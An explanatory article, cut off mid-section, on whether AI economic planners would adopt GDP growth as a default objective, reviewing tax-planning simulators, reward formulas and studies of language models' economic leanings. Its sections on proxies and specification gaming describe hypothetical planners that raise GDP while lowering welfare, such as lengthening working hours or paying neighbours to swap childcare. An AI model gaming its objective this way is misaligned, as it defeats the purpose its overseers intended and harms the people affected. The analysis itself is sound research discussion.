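# Unexamined growth targets as default objectives for AI economic planners

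## Growth targets, AI planners and proxy objectives

An AI economic planner is an AI system that chooses or recommends policy for a whole economy, such as tax rates, retirement ages or public spending. Suppose a finance ministry connects one to its data and asks it to "improve the economy". Somebody still has to say what counts as an improvement. It could mean more output, more jobs, less poverty, shorter working weeks or cleaner rivers, and these aims conflict. If the ministry's staff don't choose, the system's goal will depend on its training or default settings. An obvious candidate is growth in gross domestic product (GDP), which already leads the economic news.

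The choice of objective changes an AI planner's advice. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, let a language model set taxes in a simulated US economy and gave it a simulator for trying out policies first. Using the simulator led the model to set lower and flatter income taxes than it did unaided when the goal was to raise GDP, but higher and steeper ones when the goal was to raise a measure of social welfare.

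Finance ministries and other government agencies already use AI for limited tasks. Sweden's National Financial Management Authority uses machine learning to improve its GDP forecasts, and Korea's dBrain+ system links 63 government systems and agencies for budget and risk analysis, according to *AI in Government*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs simulates the future costs of policy decisions, according to the OECD's *AI in public financial management*. The OECD's *Data EF AI Agent* (2026) describes an assistant that helps staff at an economy and finance ministry find and summarise open data. These tools forecast, estimate costs or retrieve information, and officials still choose the policy. AI planners that set tax rates themselves do so in research simulations.

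### What GDP counts

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. The OECD describes the same total from the producers' side, as the value added by firms, non-profit institutions, government bodies and households. A baker who buys flour for one dollar and sells the loaf for three has added two dollars of value, and the miller and farmer added the other dollar. Adding these amounts gives the price of the loaf and counts the flour only once. "Growth" nearly always means growth in real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation.

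That definition leaves out a lot, including unpaid work at home. The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter of the rulebook that national statisticians follow, places unpaid child care and cooking outside the "production boundary", the line between activity that counts as production and activity that doesn't. Leisure has no market price, so if a whole country gave up its Saturdays to work, GDP would rise by the extra output, with no deduction for the lost rest. Like any total, GDP also doesn't show how income is distributed. Felling a forest adds the value of the timber to GDP, and nothing is subtracted for the air the forest used to filter.

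Nora Lustig, an economist who co-chairs a United Nations expert group on measures beyond GDP, gave a similar list in the UN's *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026): inequality, poverty, environmental degradation, health, education and peace. A planner scored only on GDP could make any of these worse without lowering its score, unless the damage later reduced output.

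Developers would choose GDP as a planner's objective mostly because it is readily available. In a draft chapter, the UN Statistics Division credits more than 70 years of common accounting rules with producing measures of economic activity that are credible, authoritative and comparable between countries. GDP gives developers a single number in familiar units, with decades of history to calibrate against. Wellbeing is harder to use because people disagree about what to include and how much weight each part deserves. In the same chapter, the Division acknowledges that critics blame the use of GDP as a welfare measure for poor policy, and adds that the people who compile the accounts routinely advise against using it that way.

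### How an accounting tool became a goal

The US government began producing national income figures after Senator Robert La Follette directed it to in 1932. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) gives two motives: a lack of statistics had made economic planning difficult in the First World War, and the Depression was under way. La Follette believed more federal spending would help end the Depression, and deciding where to spend required more information than anyone then collected. The economist Simon Kuznets ran the work, and the results reached the Senate in January 1934 as the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934).

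Kuznets measured national income, a close relative of GDP that subtracts the materials and equipment used up in production. He wrote that the services of housewives and other family members in 30 million households must be "imposing indeed", but he left them out, partly because he had no reliable way to value them. He recognized that this made his figures a worse guide to the country's productivity, because work inside the family had grown in the slump while the market economy shrank. Market prices also distorted the figures, since a nation with a rich upper class will value personal services to the rich more highly than a more equal nation would. And no income figure covered the "intensity and unpleasantness" of the effort behind it. He therefore warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income".

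That line has become famous, unlike a more favourable passage a few paragraphs earlier. There Kuznets wrote that total income, corrected for changes in the value of money and divided by population, does shed light on movements in economic welfare. He criticised careless readers, such as those who took a 30 percent fall in national income to mean a 30 percent fall in welfare. Both sides of the current debate over growth can fairly cite him in support.

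Kuznets later wanted to go further and subtract spending on armaments, as a disservice to society. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, explains that he lost because the president would soon want a measure of the country's total capacity to produce, and would not want extra arms spending to show up as a fall in output. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Background and limits to GDP* recounts that the United Nations issued its System of National Accounts in 1953, with GDP as the headline figure.

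An explicit international growth target followed in November 1961. The US government proposed it, according to a letter listed by Dodis, the Swiss diplomatic archive, and the OECD's first ministerial council adopted it in Paris about ten days later. The target was for the twenty member countries together to raise real gross national product by 50 percent between 1960 and 1970, or roughly 4.1 percent a year. (Gross national product counts what a country's residents earn from production anywhere; GDP counts production inside its borders.) In the communiqué, reprinted in Hansard (1961), the record of the British Parliament, the ministers justified rapid growth only as a means to other ends. They argued that it provides a foundation for rising living standards, keeps employment high, supports open trade and lets rich countries give more help to poor ones.

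Governments still set growth targets. China's target for 2026 is GDP growth of 4.5 to 5 percent, "while striving for better in practice", according to Xinhua's *China releases full text of government work report* (2026). Caixin's *With 4.5%-5% Growth Target, China Aims to Create Space for Reform* (2026) reports that this is lower than the "around 5%" target of 2023 to 2025. India's government is aiming for growth of about 7 percent in its 2026–27 budget, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Budget Frames AI as Cross-Sector Growth Enabler*.

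China's government sets its growth target alongside targets for unemployment, new urban jobs, consumer prices, the balance of payments and the grain harvest, so growth is not its only aim. But two other targets on the list are tied to GDP. Personal income is to rise in step with GDP, and carbon dioxide emissions are to fall by around 3.8 percent per unit of GDP. If the economy grows by 4.5 to 5 percent, total emissions can rise by 0.5 to 1 percent and still meet that target.

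Other official bodies have been trying to widen the list of measures. New Zealand built its 2019 budget around wellbeing, and the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026) responds to a request from member states for a limited set of indicators to use alongside GDP. The United Nations doesn't propose dropping GDP, which it still calls an essential measure of economic output.

### How an AI planner works

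An AI planner runs in a loop. It observes the economy, picks a policy, waits for households and firms to respond, receives a score, and starts again from the new situation. Mi and colleagues write one turn of the loop, leaving aside the score, as

sₜ → oₜ → aₜ → sₜ₊₁

Here sₜ is the full state of the economy at time t, from the price level down to each household's savings. Each participant sees only part of this state and acts on what they see, and oₜ collects these partial observations. The action aₜ combines everyone's choices, including the government's new tax rates and each household's decisions about work and spending. A transition model, a set of equations for how markets and institutions turn those actions into results, produces the next state.

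In a simulation, the responses come from artificial households. Those in *Economic World Model* learned from US survey records of families' spending and working hours. In a real economy, the responses would come from people, who take time to adjust. Simulated workers also need time in *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, where a language model sets taxes and the workers adapt to them. When the model changed the tax schedule after only 5 or 10 steps, the workers had no chance to settle and social welfare stalled below 65 percent of the best attainable level.

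The score comes from a reward function, the formula that rates outcomes and that the system learns, or receives instructions, to raise. The AI Economist, a tax planner that Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, shows where it fits. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets the problem out, the planner looks for the tax policy that gives the largest value of

E Σ βᵗ · swfₜ

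The term swfₜ is the social welfare function at time t, which combines the wellbeing of all individuals into one score. The discount factor β, usually just below one, makes later periods count for less. The Σ adds up the periods, and the E averages over chance events.

Replacing swfₜ with GDP growth would turn this into a growth planner, with the same observations, learning method and simulated households. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for building such simulations, lists three possible rewards for the fiscal authority, which sets taxes and spending: GDP growth, equality and welfare. The central bank's reward is stable inflation and GDP, and the pension authority's is a sustainable pension fund.

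A planner that uses reinforcement learning learns the goal by trial and error, over many scored attempts. A language model can read the goal in its instructions. In *Economic World Model*, the language model then proposed several policies, ran each one through the simulator and kept the one it judged best. An official can also give a language model only a phrase like "improve the economy", with no formula, and then the model's own interpretation of improvement serves as the reward function.

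### Proxies, and what goes wrong with them

GDP growth in a reward function is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Proxies are unavoidable and often fine. Schools, for example, use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and the two are correlated up to a point.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once somebody uses it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The link weakens partly because people react to the target. Mi and colleagues cite a related argument by the economist Robert Lucas, who wrote in 1976 that a change of policy alters people's expectations and behavior, so a pattern that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

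A proxy can also fail because it omits something, even if nobody reacts to it. Suppose a worker produces 20 dollars of output an hour, and each extra hour in the week tires her more than the last. The fatigue and lost family time from the 30th hour are as bad for her as losing 10 dollars. For the 40th hour the equivalent loss is 20 dollars, and for the 50th it is 30. Up to 40 hours, more work raises both GDP and her welfare. After that, each hour still adds 20 dollars to GDP but leaves her worse off. A planner scored on GDP has no reason to stop at 40 hours, because the 50th hour adds as much to GDP as the 30th.

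Specification gaming is a cruder failure, in which a system meets an objective as written but defeats its purpose. For example, a planner could pay two neighbours 20,000 dollars a year each to look after each other's children instead of their own. The work would now fall inside the production boundary and GDP would be 40,000 dollars higher, but the same two adults would be giving the same amount of care.

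### Targets and maximisation

The damage a poor proxy can do depends on how hard the planner optimises for it. A growth target is a stated rate that a government or planner can aim for and reach. Growth maximisation means choosing whatever policy yields the highest GDP, however high growth already is.

Capping a planner's reward for growth at a target takes only a small change to the reward function, but it has a large effect on which policies the planner chooses. Suppose the score rises with growth up to 4.5 percent and then stays flat. A policy that delivers 5 percent growth and one that delivers 7 percent score the same, so the planner can choose between them on other grounds, such as poverty or pollution. If the score is growth itself, the planner chooses the 7 percent policy regardless of its other effects.

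Governments with growth targets can use that slack for other goals, but a planner that maximises growth can't. According to Jiemian's *China sets 2026 GDP growth target at about 4.5%–5%*, Premier Li Qiang said the target would leave room for structural adjustment, risk prevention and reform.

The line between meeting a growth target and maximising growth is not perfectly clear in practice. Under the instruction to keep "striving for better in practice", more growth is still better once officials have passed the target, which is a step towards maximisation. Annual targets also don't limit the size of the economy. A government that meets a 4.5 percent growth target every year doubles its GDP about every sixteen years. A target set higher than the economy can reach puts officials under pressure to fake the result.

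### Three separate claims

The worry about growth as a default goal for AI planners bundles together three claims:

1. AI planners will have growth as their goal, either because their designers put it there or because the systems adopt it when nobody specifies anything else.
2. A planner that pursues growth hard enough will reduce people's welfare, or at least stop improving it.
3. The people who live under such a planner do not endorse growth as its goal, where endorsement means acceptance shown by a survey, a vote or informed deliberation.

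Each of these claims can be true without the others. The AI Economist and *LLM Economist* both maximise social welfare functions. If real planners follow them, the claim about welfare could be correct but apply only to planners that nobody builds. Growth could also track welfare a long way up the income scale, as its defenders hold, and planners that pursued it would then do people a lot of good, even people who had told a survey that they wanted something else. Nor would public endorsement of a growth plan show that it improves welfare, since voters could approve a plan whose harms fall mainly on people who are not yet born.

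## The objectives that AI planning systems are given

People who expect AI planners to pursue growth usually argue that companies and governments build AI inside economies that already pursue growth, so the systems will adopt the same goal. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) makes a recent version of this argument from the standpoint of post-growth economics, an umbrella term for views that reject GDP growth as the goal of rich countries. O'Neill and colleagues argue that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values, is partly economic, because an economy that isn't aligned with human wellbeing is unlikely to produce AI that is. If developers build human-level AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, they write, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal".

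Eight years earlier, Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reached a similar worry through a thought experiment. Pueyo starts by assuming away the usual technical fear. Programmers have learned to make superintelligent AI do what they intend, firms put it to work, and governments leave markets almost entirely alone. Firms that grow faster then crowd out the rest. Growth depends on retained earnings, the money that firms keep after paying everyone else, which for all firms together comes to

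RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

F is output, w·L is the wage bill, i·K is what firms pay to the owners of capital, δ·K is the wear on equipment and g is net tax. Competition reduces each amount subtracted from output. Wages fall to the least that keeps a person alive and working, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Payments to owners fall to zero, since a firm that pays no dividends can reinvest more and outgrow one that pays them. With so little income reaching households, firms produce mainly for other firms' investment. The economy then grows without benefiting anyone, even though no programmer chose that goal.

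Pueyo's argument has a gap when applied to AI economic planners, because its mechanism concerns the growth of firms rather than GDP. A firm may double in size by buying its largest rival without changing GDP. Pueyo concedes that it is unclear whether an economy in which every firm maximises its own growth would maximise total growth. Competition also eliminates firms far more directly than it eliminates finance ministries. Pueyo answers that globalisation has already reduced governments to players in a global market. This does not show that slow-growing governments disappear, though it may well be true of corporate tax rates.

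### How growth could reach a planner

O'Neill and colleagues do not distinguish between several mechanisms that they present as dangers: training AI on the idea of endless growth, an AI "tasked with" maximising GDP, and technology companies competing for profit, data and market dominance. These need to be separated because each would require different evidence and a different remedy.

A planner most directly acquires a growth objective when a designer writes growth into its explicit reward, the formula that scores it. Researchers publish these formulas, so anyone can check them. Some include GDP growth, and the remedy is to edit the formula.

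A government could also give an AI planner an official mandate as an instruction. Some governments, such as China's, set growth targets, and at least one research simulator builds such a target into a planner's score. There is no known case of a real government giving its growth target to an AI system. If one did, engineers wouldn't have the authority to change the goal on their own, because it would belong to whoever set the mandate.

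A growth objective might also come, less obviously, from training text. Much economic writing treats growth as good news, and a language model trained on it might favour growth when nobody specifies a goal. O'Neill and colleagues assert that training on the idea of growth is dangerous, but they did not test whether it has this effect on any AI system. Researchers can test this by giving models economic choices and recording which options they choose.

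If competition between firms selects for AIs that pursue growth, as Pueyo proposes, the problem would be the hardest to fix, because a firm that gave its AI a gentler goal would lose ground to its rivals. The evidence that competition has this effect is indirect. Pueyo draws on several schools of economists who hold, contrary to mainstream theory, that firms tend to maximise growth rather than profit. He then extends the idea to a world with almost no legal or technical limits, but gives no example of competition producing a growth-seeking planner.

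### The AI Economist

The explicit reward is the best documented of these routes. The best-known early system is the tax planner that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built in *The AI Economist*. Its main simulations had only four or ten workers, so the system is now of historical interest. But its objectives are worth setting out in full because later tax planners have kept them.

The workers live on a grid in a small world called Gather-Trade-Build. They collect wood and stone, trade with each other, and build houses that pay between 10 and 30 coins each, depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes effort. The planner taxes their income and returns the revenue to them in equal shares. Each run lasts ten tax years.

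Each worker learns by trial and error to raise its own utility, which goes up with coins and down with labour. The planner also learns. It sees incomes and market prices but not skills, and at the start of each tax year it sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. Over many runs it learns which rates raise its score. Training both together is unstable because each side's best choice keeps changing as the other side learns. Workers who face heavy taxes before they have learned to earn anything may stop working, which gives the planner misleading feedback. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the utility penalty for labour first and taxes afterwards, and exposed the workers to random tax schedules before the planner began to learn.

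They gave the planner either of two objectives. One multiplies equality by productivity:

swf = equality × productivity

equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

productivity = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N

N is the number of workers, each C is the number of coins one worker has, and the Gini index measures inequality and is zero when everyone has the same amount. New coins enter the simulation only when somebody builds a house. Productivity is therefore the value of what the workers have produced so far, which is the simulation's closest equivalent to GDP.

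Suppose two workers have 30 and 10 coins. The Gini index is 0.25, so equality is 0.5 and the score is 20. The planner then raises taxes, the better-off worker puts in less effort, and the two end up with 22 and 14 coins. Output has fallen by a tenth, from 40 to 36, but equality has risen to 0.78 and the score to 28, so the planner selects the smaller, more equal economy.

The formula is far from growth maximisation. Multiplied out, it is a weighted sum of everyone's coins, with weights that depend on rank. With four workers, each coin counts 2 if it belongs to the poorest, 4/3 for the next, 2/3 for the next, and nothing if it belongs to the richest. Extra output that goes entirely to the richest worker therefore leaves the score unchanged. Still, no level of output is enough, because doubling everyone's coins doubles the score. The formula also leaves out effort, so the score is the same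 whether the workers earned their coins in a short week or an exhausting one.

The other objective does count effort. It adds up the workers' utilities, with more weight on the poor:

swf = Σ ωᵢ · uᵢ, where ωᵢ is proportional to 1/Cᵢ

uᵢ = (Cᵢ^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − Lᵢ

Lᵢ is the total labour of worker i, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value to someone who already has many. A worker with a quarter of another's income gets four times the weight. The objective doesn't include total output, so more production helps only if it raises the workers' utility after subtracting the labour it took.

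Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with an economy without taxes, with a version of the US federal income tax, and with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the form given in *LLM Economist*, Saez's best tax rate on the next dollar at a given income is

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

G is the value society puts on extra money for people above that income, and a describes how quickly the number of earners falls as income rises past that level. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. With G at 0.2 and a at 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a rate of 62 percent, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives 44 percent.

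The AI planner was first tested in a simpler economy of 100 workers, where the planner and the workers each decide only once and the right answer is known from theory. It found almost the same tax schedule as the Saez formula. In Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, the planner scored more than 8 percent higher than the formula on weighted utility and more than 12 percent higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 percent and 8.6 percent.

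The comparison was fair to Saez's formula, because Zheng and colleagues used the elasticity that gave it its best score. That value was about 3, while a standard estimate was about 0.87. The formula still scored lower because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led that worker to buy less wood and stone, and the incomes of the two least skilled workers fell too.

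In these simulations, the economy without taxes always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. A planner scored only on productivity would have had an incentive to abolish taxes. Zheng and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that the designer can use any objective, so they could have chosen growth but did not. They also wrote that their results were not ready to be used as real policy.

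### Later planners

EconGym, the simulation toolkit from 2025, is a good reason to read formulas as well as labels. Mi and colleagues built it partly because they found collecting wood and stone too far removed from a real economy. Its pension authority, whose stated goal is a sustainable fund, sets the retirement age, the contribution rate and the rate at which the fund must grow. But the formula for its reward is

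Yₜ / Yₜ₋₁ − 1

where Y is GDP. This is simply the growth rate of GDP, and it is identical to the reward for a growth-seeking fiscal authority. The fund's balance comes in only through a separate rule about how fast it must grow.

The difference could affect when people retire. Mi and colleagues ran the same simulated population with retirement ages from 60 to 70. Later retirement raised GDP but lowered social welfare and utility per person. The fund lasted 15 years longer when people retired at 70 than when they retired at 60. A pension authority rewarded for growth has a reason to keep people at work even when the fund doesn't need their contributions. Y is also oddly defined as nominal GDP, which isn't adjusted for inflation, so the reward as written would treat a rise in prices as growth.

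EconGym's central bank shows how an official mandate can become a score. Its reward is

exp(−[(π − π\*)² + λ(g − g\*)²])

where π is inflation, g is growth, λ sets the relative importance of the two, and the starred values are their targets. Mi and colleagues treat the targets as given by national policy, typically about 2 percent for inflation and 5 percent for growth, much like China's growth target at the time. This is a true target, in that the bank loses as much for growth of 7 percent as for growth of 3 percent.

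Researchers also use GDP to judge planners after the fact. Mi and colleagues tested 33 combinations of policy methods and described one as a top performer, partly because it had the highest GDP. It used the Saez formula for taxes, reinforcement learning for pensions and a language model for the central bank. Its GDP was 32 percent higher than in a run where only a central bank was active, following a standard interest-rate rule. But average labour was also 29 percent higher, and total welfare was 7 percent lower, so it would not have ranked first on welfare.

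Other researchers have replaced the learned planner with a language model. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave the model no reward formula. In the prompt, they listed the incomes and wealth of fifty simulated households, the tax rates so far, and recent figures for productivity and equality, then asked for rates that would build the society "you consider best for society". Of the systems described here, this comes closest to testing what a model does when nobody specifies a goal. The model prioritized equality but gave up some of it when productivity dropped sharply.

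The test isn't clean, though, because the prompt showed only two indicators of success, productivity and equality, so the model had little else to go on. A prompt that also reported working hours or pollution might have produced different taxes. Wang and colleagues then scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity, as in the AI Economist. Over ten simulated years, the language model scored higher than the Saez formula, the US federal tax schedule and an economy without taxes.

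Wang and colleagues' economy without taxes had the lowest productivity of the four, whereas in the AI Economist the economy without taxes had the highest. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues measure productivity as average household wealth. A planner told to maximise "productivity" could reach opposite conclusions about taxation in the two simulators.

The planner in *LLM Economist* has an explicit objective, and output is not part of it. It adds up every worker's utility divided by that worker's income before tax:

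swf = Σ uᵢ / zᵢ

In one version, the workers also lose utility when they are dissatisfied with the tax system. A language model plays each worker and determines whether that worker is satisfied, so an entrepreneur who resents high taxes can directly lower the planner's score. The planner increased social welfare by 93 percent compared with the actual US tax brackets.

The abstract describes this as an improvement on Saez, but the detailed results don't support that. A Saez-style schedule, tuned by trying out variations, did better, gaining 114 percent over the US brackets, though it had the advantage that the tuning began from the language model's own solution. The Saez schedule also did best in a simpler test with three brackets.

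The table sets these objectives side by side. EconGym has a row for each authority because their rewards differ.

| System | What the planner controls | Objective | Does GDP appear in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist (2022) | Income tax rates in seven brackets | Equality × productivity, or utility weighted towards the poor | Total output is a factor in the former, absent from the latter |
| EconGym, fiscal authority (2025) | Taxes and public spending | GDP growth, equality or welfare | Yes, as one of three choices |
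| EconGym, central bank (2025) | Interest rate and bank reserves | Inflation and growth close to their targets | Yes, as a target |
| EconGym, pension authority (2025) | Retirement age, contributions, required fund growth | Labelled fund sustainability, written as GDP growth | Yes, as the whole reward |
| TaxAgent (2025) | Income tax rates in seven brackets | The model's own idea of what is best for society | No, though the prompt reports productivity |
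| LLM Economist (2025) | Income tax rates in three or seven brackets | Utility weighted towards the poor | No |

### What governments use AI for

Governments have so far given AI narrower work, such as the forecasting and budget analysis that the OECD describes in Sweden, Korea and Australia.

*От тестов к практике* ("From tests to practice") (Голубничая, 2026) reports that Russia's finance ministry already uses AI to review spending requests and forecast revenue, and that it intends to integrate AI fully into its main areas of work by the next budget cycle. Olga Borisova, who teaches corporate finance at a university attached to the Russian government, told the same outlet that the ministry had three pilot projects under way. The ministry's policy document for 2027 to 2029 includes a plan to forecast federal revenue with AI models, as Ведомости reported in *Минфин планирует использовать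 ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026).

The obvious goal in forecasting revenue is accuracy. The ministry can compare each forecast with what it later collects, without deciding what a good society looks like. Reviewing spending requests is closer to planning, because a review tool needs a standard for a good request. The ministry could choose legality, value for money or expected growth. If it chose expected growth, a clinic for the elderly would probably rank below a motorway, even if an official signed off on every item.

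None of these examples shows a government handing tax or budget decisions to an AI system, or setting growth as an AI system's goal. The examples cover only four countries, so they don't rule out either practice elsewhere.

### How often growth is the goal

Growth is one of several objectives used in the research systems. In EconGym, it is the pension authority's only reward, a target for the central bank and an optional objective for the fiscal authority. *Economic World Model* tested both GDP and welfare as goals. The other tax planners aim for welfare or a balance between output and equality, or leave the goal to the language model.

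Designers of AI tax planners do inherit a goal, but from a branch of economics that never used GDP as its target. *LLM Economist* traces its objective to James Mirrlees, whose 1971 model of income taxation maximised people's utility instead of their income after tax. Later research on optimal taxation kept that practice, and the designers of AI planners adopted it along with the formulas. This partly supports O'Neill and colleagues, since designers do seem to reuse existing goals, but it counts against the idea that the goal they reuse is always growth.

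Convenience seems to explain why EconGym's pension authority has a growth objective. The designers had already written a growth formula for the fiscal authority, and every government agent already observed GDP. A reward based on the pension fund's health would have taken more thought. An objective chosen this way is easy to miss, because an official who read only the summary would believe that the system was protecting pensions.

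Planners built for finance ministries may be more likely than these research systems to have growth as their objective. Academics who study taxation are used to weighing output against equality and can choose any objective that makes an interesting paper. A finance ministry publishes growth forecasts and may have a growth target to meet. If its staff asked for a planner and left the objective to the contractor, that target would be the easiest objective to copy.

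## What language models weigh when they judge economic policy

A finance ministry official can get economic advice from AI without commissioning a planner, by pasting a draft tax reform into a general-purpose language model and asking whether the cabinet should adopt it. With no formula to define a good reform, the answer depends on leanings that the model acquired in training. International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff have already tested models on similar material, the Fund's reports about member countries, in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026). If training on economic writing teaches models to pursue growth, as O'Neill and colleagues fear, the models' judgements of policy are a good place to look for evidence.

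### Chupilkin's experiment

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) ran a conjoint experiment, a method political scientists use to study voters. Respondents rate packages whose features vary systematically, and the researcher uses the ratings to estimate how much each feature matters.

Each prompt gave the model a job, such as finance minister or central bank governor of "Country X", and one of five policies to judge: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, trade liberalisation, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. The prompt then listed two-year projections for growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality, public debt, environmental harm and financial stability. Each of these seven outcomes had a higher and a lower version, which makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations for each policy and 640 in all. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, had to reply with a single number from 0 (definitely reject)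 to 100 (definitely adopt). Chupilkin ran every combination 100 times, which produced 64,000 answers, and fitted the equation

score = a + b₁·growth + b₂·unemployment + … + b₇·financial risk

Each outcome is coded 1 for its higher version and 0 for its lower one, so each b is how many points the score changes when that outcome goes from lower to higher.

Higher growth raised the score by only 2.9 points. Higher unemployment lowered it by 15.9, environmental harm by 14.5, inequality by 14.3, financial risk by 12.7, debt by 9.0 and inflation by 7.1. By these averages, a policy with high growth and high unemployment scores 13 points below one with low growth and low unemployment.

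The weights also depended on the policy. Growth counted most for regulatory reform, at 5.5 points, and made no measurable difference to the interest-rate decision. In that decision, inflation counted for 12.9 points, more than twice its weight for any other policy.

Chupilkin then repeated the fiscal-stimulus scenario with four other models, collecting 12,800 answers from each. The table shows how many points each outcome added to or subtracted from the score.

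| Outcome | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher growth | +2.2 | +6.3 | +0.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| Higher inflation | −5.9 | −6.9 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 | −17.7 | −6.8 | −5.8 | −12.4 |
| Higher financial risk | −12.9 | −15.0 | −8.5 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Higher inequality | −12.5 | −16.3 | −9.2 | −9.9 | −17.4 |
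| More environmental harm | −11.5 | −22.6 | −6.8 | −10.4 | −15.4 |
| Higher unemployment | −17.5 | −36.1 | −12.1 | −41.7 | −22.6 |

Unemployment counted most for every model. Growth counted least for four of the five, and for Claude Sonnet 3.5 only inflation counted less.

### Why growth scored so low

Part of the result comes from the wording. Growth rose 0.5 percentage points above the IMF's forecast in the "lower" version and 2 points above it in the "higher" version, so none of the policies shown to the models damaged growth. By contrast, the Gini measure of inequality rose or fell by two points, and emissions also either rose or fell.

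An effect of 2.9 points for a difference of 1.5 percentage points is about 2 points per percentage point. As a rough correction, if growth had ranged from 2 percentage points below the forecast to 2 above it, the same rate would give an effect of about 8 points. That would be slightly larger than the effect of inflation, but not much more than half the effect of inequality. The comparison would still be loose, because a four-point change in the Gini index usually takes a country many years, while growth forecasts often differ by a percentage point or more.

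The experiment also separates growth from most of the reasons governments want it. Faster growth usually brings jobs and tax revenue, and the OECD's ministers defended their 1961 target partly by arguing that it would keep employment high. But each prompt had already fixed unemployment and debt, so higher growth could add only extra output. A model that gives extra output a low weight might still favor growth for its other effects. In a recession, a planner with these weights might pursue growth quite hard, as the quickest way to reduce unemployment.

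All five models date from 2024. They had to answer with one number and no reasoning, whereas current models usually reason at length before they give advice.

In December 2025 Chupilkin revised the paper, and the new version no longer supports the claim that growth hardly matters to language models. Most models now show a "strong preference for high growth", along with low unemployment and low inequality, and put these ahead of low inflation and low public debt. The earlier results for unemployment and inequality held up. The revision also found loss aversion, meaning that the models weigh losses more heavily than gains. This fits the idea that growth looked unimportant in the original experiment because no policy ever reduced it, though other changes to the experiment may have contributed to the different result.

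### What other studies find

Most surveys of language models cover growth only briefly. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 questions from a long-running German survey of environmental attitudes. The survey has two scales, one measuring feelings about the environment and the other beliefs. Nineteen models scored as greener than the average German on both scales, and only four scored as less green on both.

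Three of the ten questions about beliefs concern growth. They ask whether the industrialised world has already reached natural limits to growth, whether people must find ways to live well without depending on it, and whether "we need more economic growth in the future" even at the environment's expense. But Kunkel and colleagues report only a combined score, which could hide a preference for growth. A model that gave the most pro-growth answer to all three questions and the greenest answer to the other seven would still score 7 out of 10, which is within the range of 6 to 10 that the models scored.

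The models' answers appeared less favorable to the environment when they involved putting a price on emissions. When asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most models gave figures between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300 euros. Kunkel and colleagues are wary of reading much into these answers because the models sometimes handled large sums erratically.

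Becchetti and Solferino (2025), in *Unveiling Biases in AI*, asked ChatGPT 16 questions from the European Social Survey about inequality, civil rights, the environment and the role of government. ChatGPT's self-rating was slightly left of centre. Europeans who gave similar answers placed themselves an average of 2.8 points further left on an 11-point scale. The gap was largest on the environment, at 4.1 points, and there was no clear gap on the size of government.

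None of those 16 questions mentions growth. The method also probably exaggerates the gap, because Becchetti and Solferino matched ChatGPT's answers to each political group's average answers. A very firm "yes" to protecting the environment will match only the greenest group's average, even if many centrists gave the same answer.

The World Values Survey asks people to choose between growth and the environment. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) uses that survey to study language models' values, but only six of its roughly 280 questions concern economic values. A model's overall resemblance to a country's people therefore reveals little about how it would weigh growth.

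Dividing up a budget is closer to a planner's job than answering a survey. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) had four models divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. The prompt called the model "a public policy expert" and described each country's problems, but set no overall goal. On average, the models gave about 11 percent of the money to employment, twice the real share, which fits the heavy weight on unemployment in Chupilkin's results. The models gave pensions about 15 percent, compared with a real share of 40 to 45 percent.

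The pension comparison overstates the difference because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, while the real shares leave almost no room for these areas. If we count only pensions, health, family, employment and housing, pensions received about a quarter of the models' money and about half of the real budgets. The prompt for Spain also mentioned youth unemployment and a housing crisis, which may have led the models to give those areas more money, although it mentioned an ageing population too.

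These studies broadly match Chupilkin's findings on jobs and the environment. They don't isolate growth, so they can confirm neither the small effect in the original experiment nor the strong preference in the revision.

### Beliefs about cause and effect

Two planners with the same goal can recommend opposite policies if they disagree about what works, such as whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested such beliefs by having 20 language models predict 1,056 findings from leading economics and finance journals. They picked findings on which supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would expect different results.

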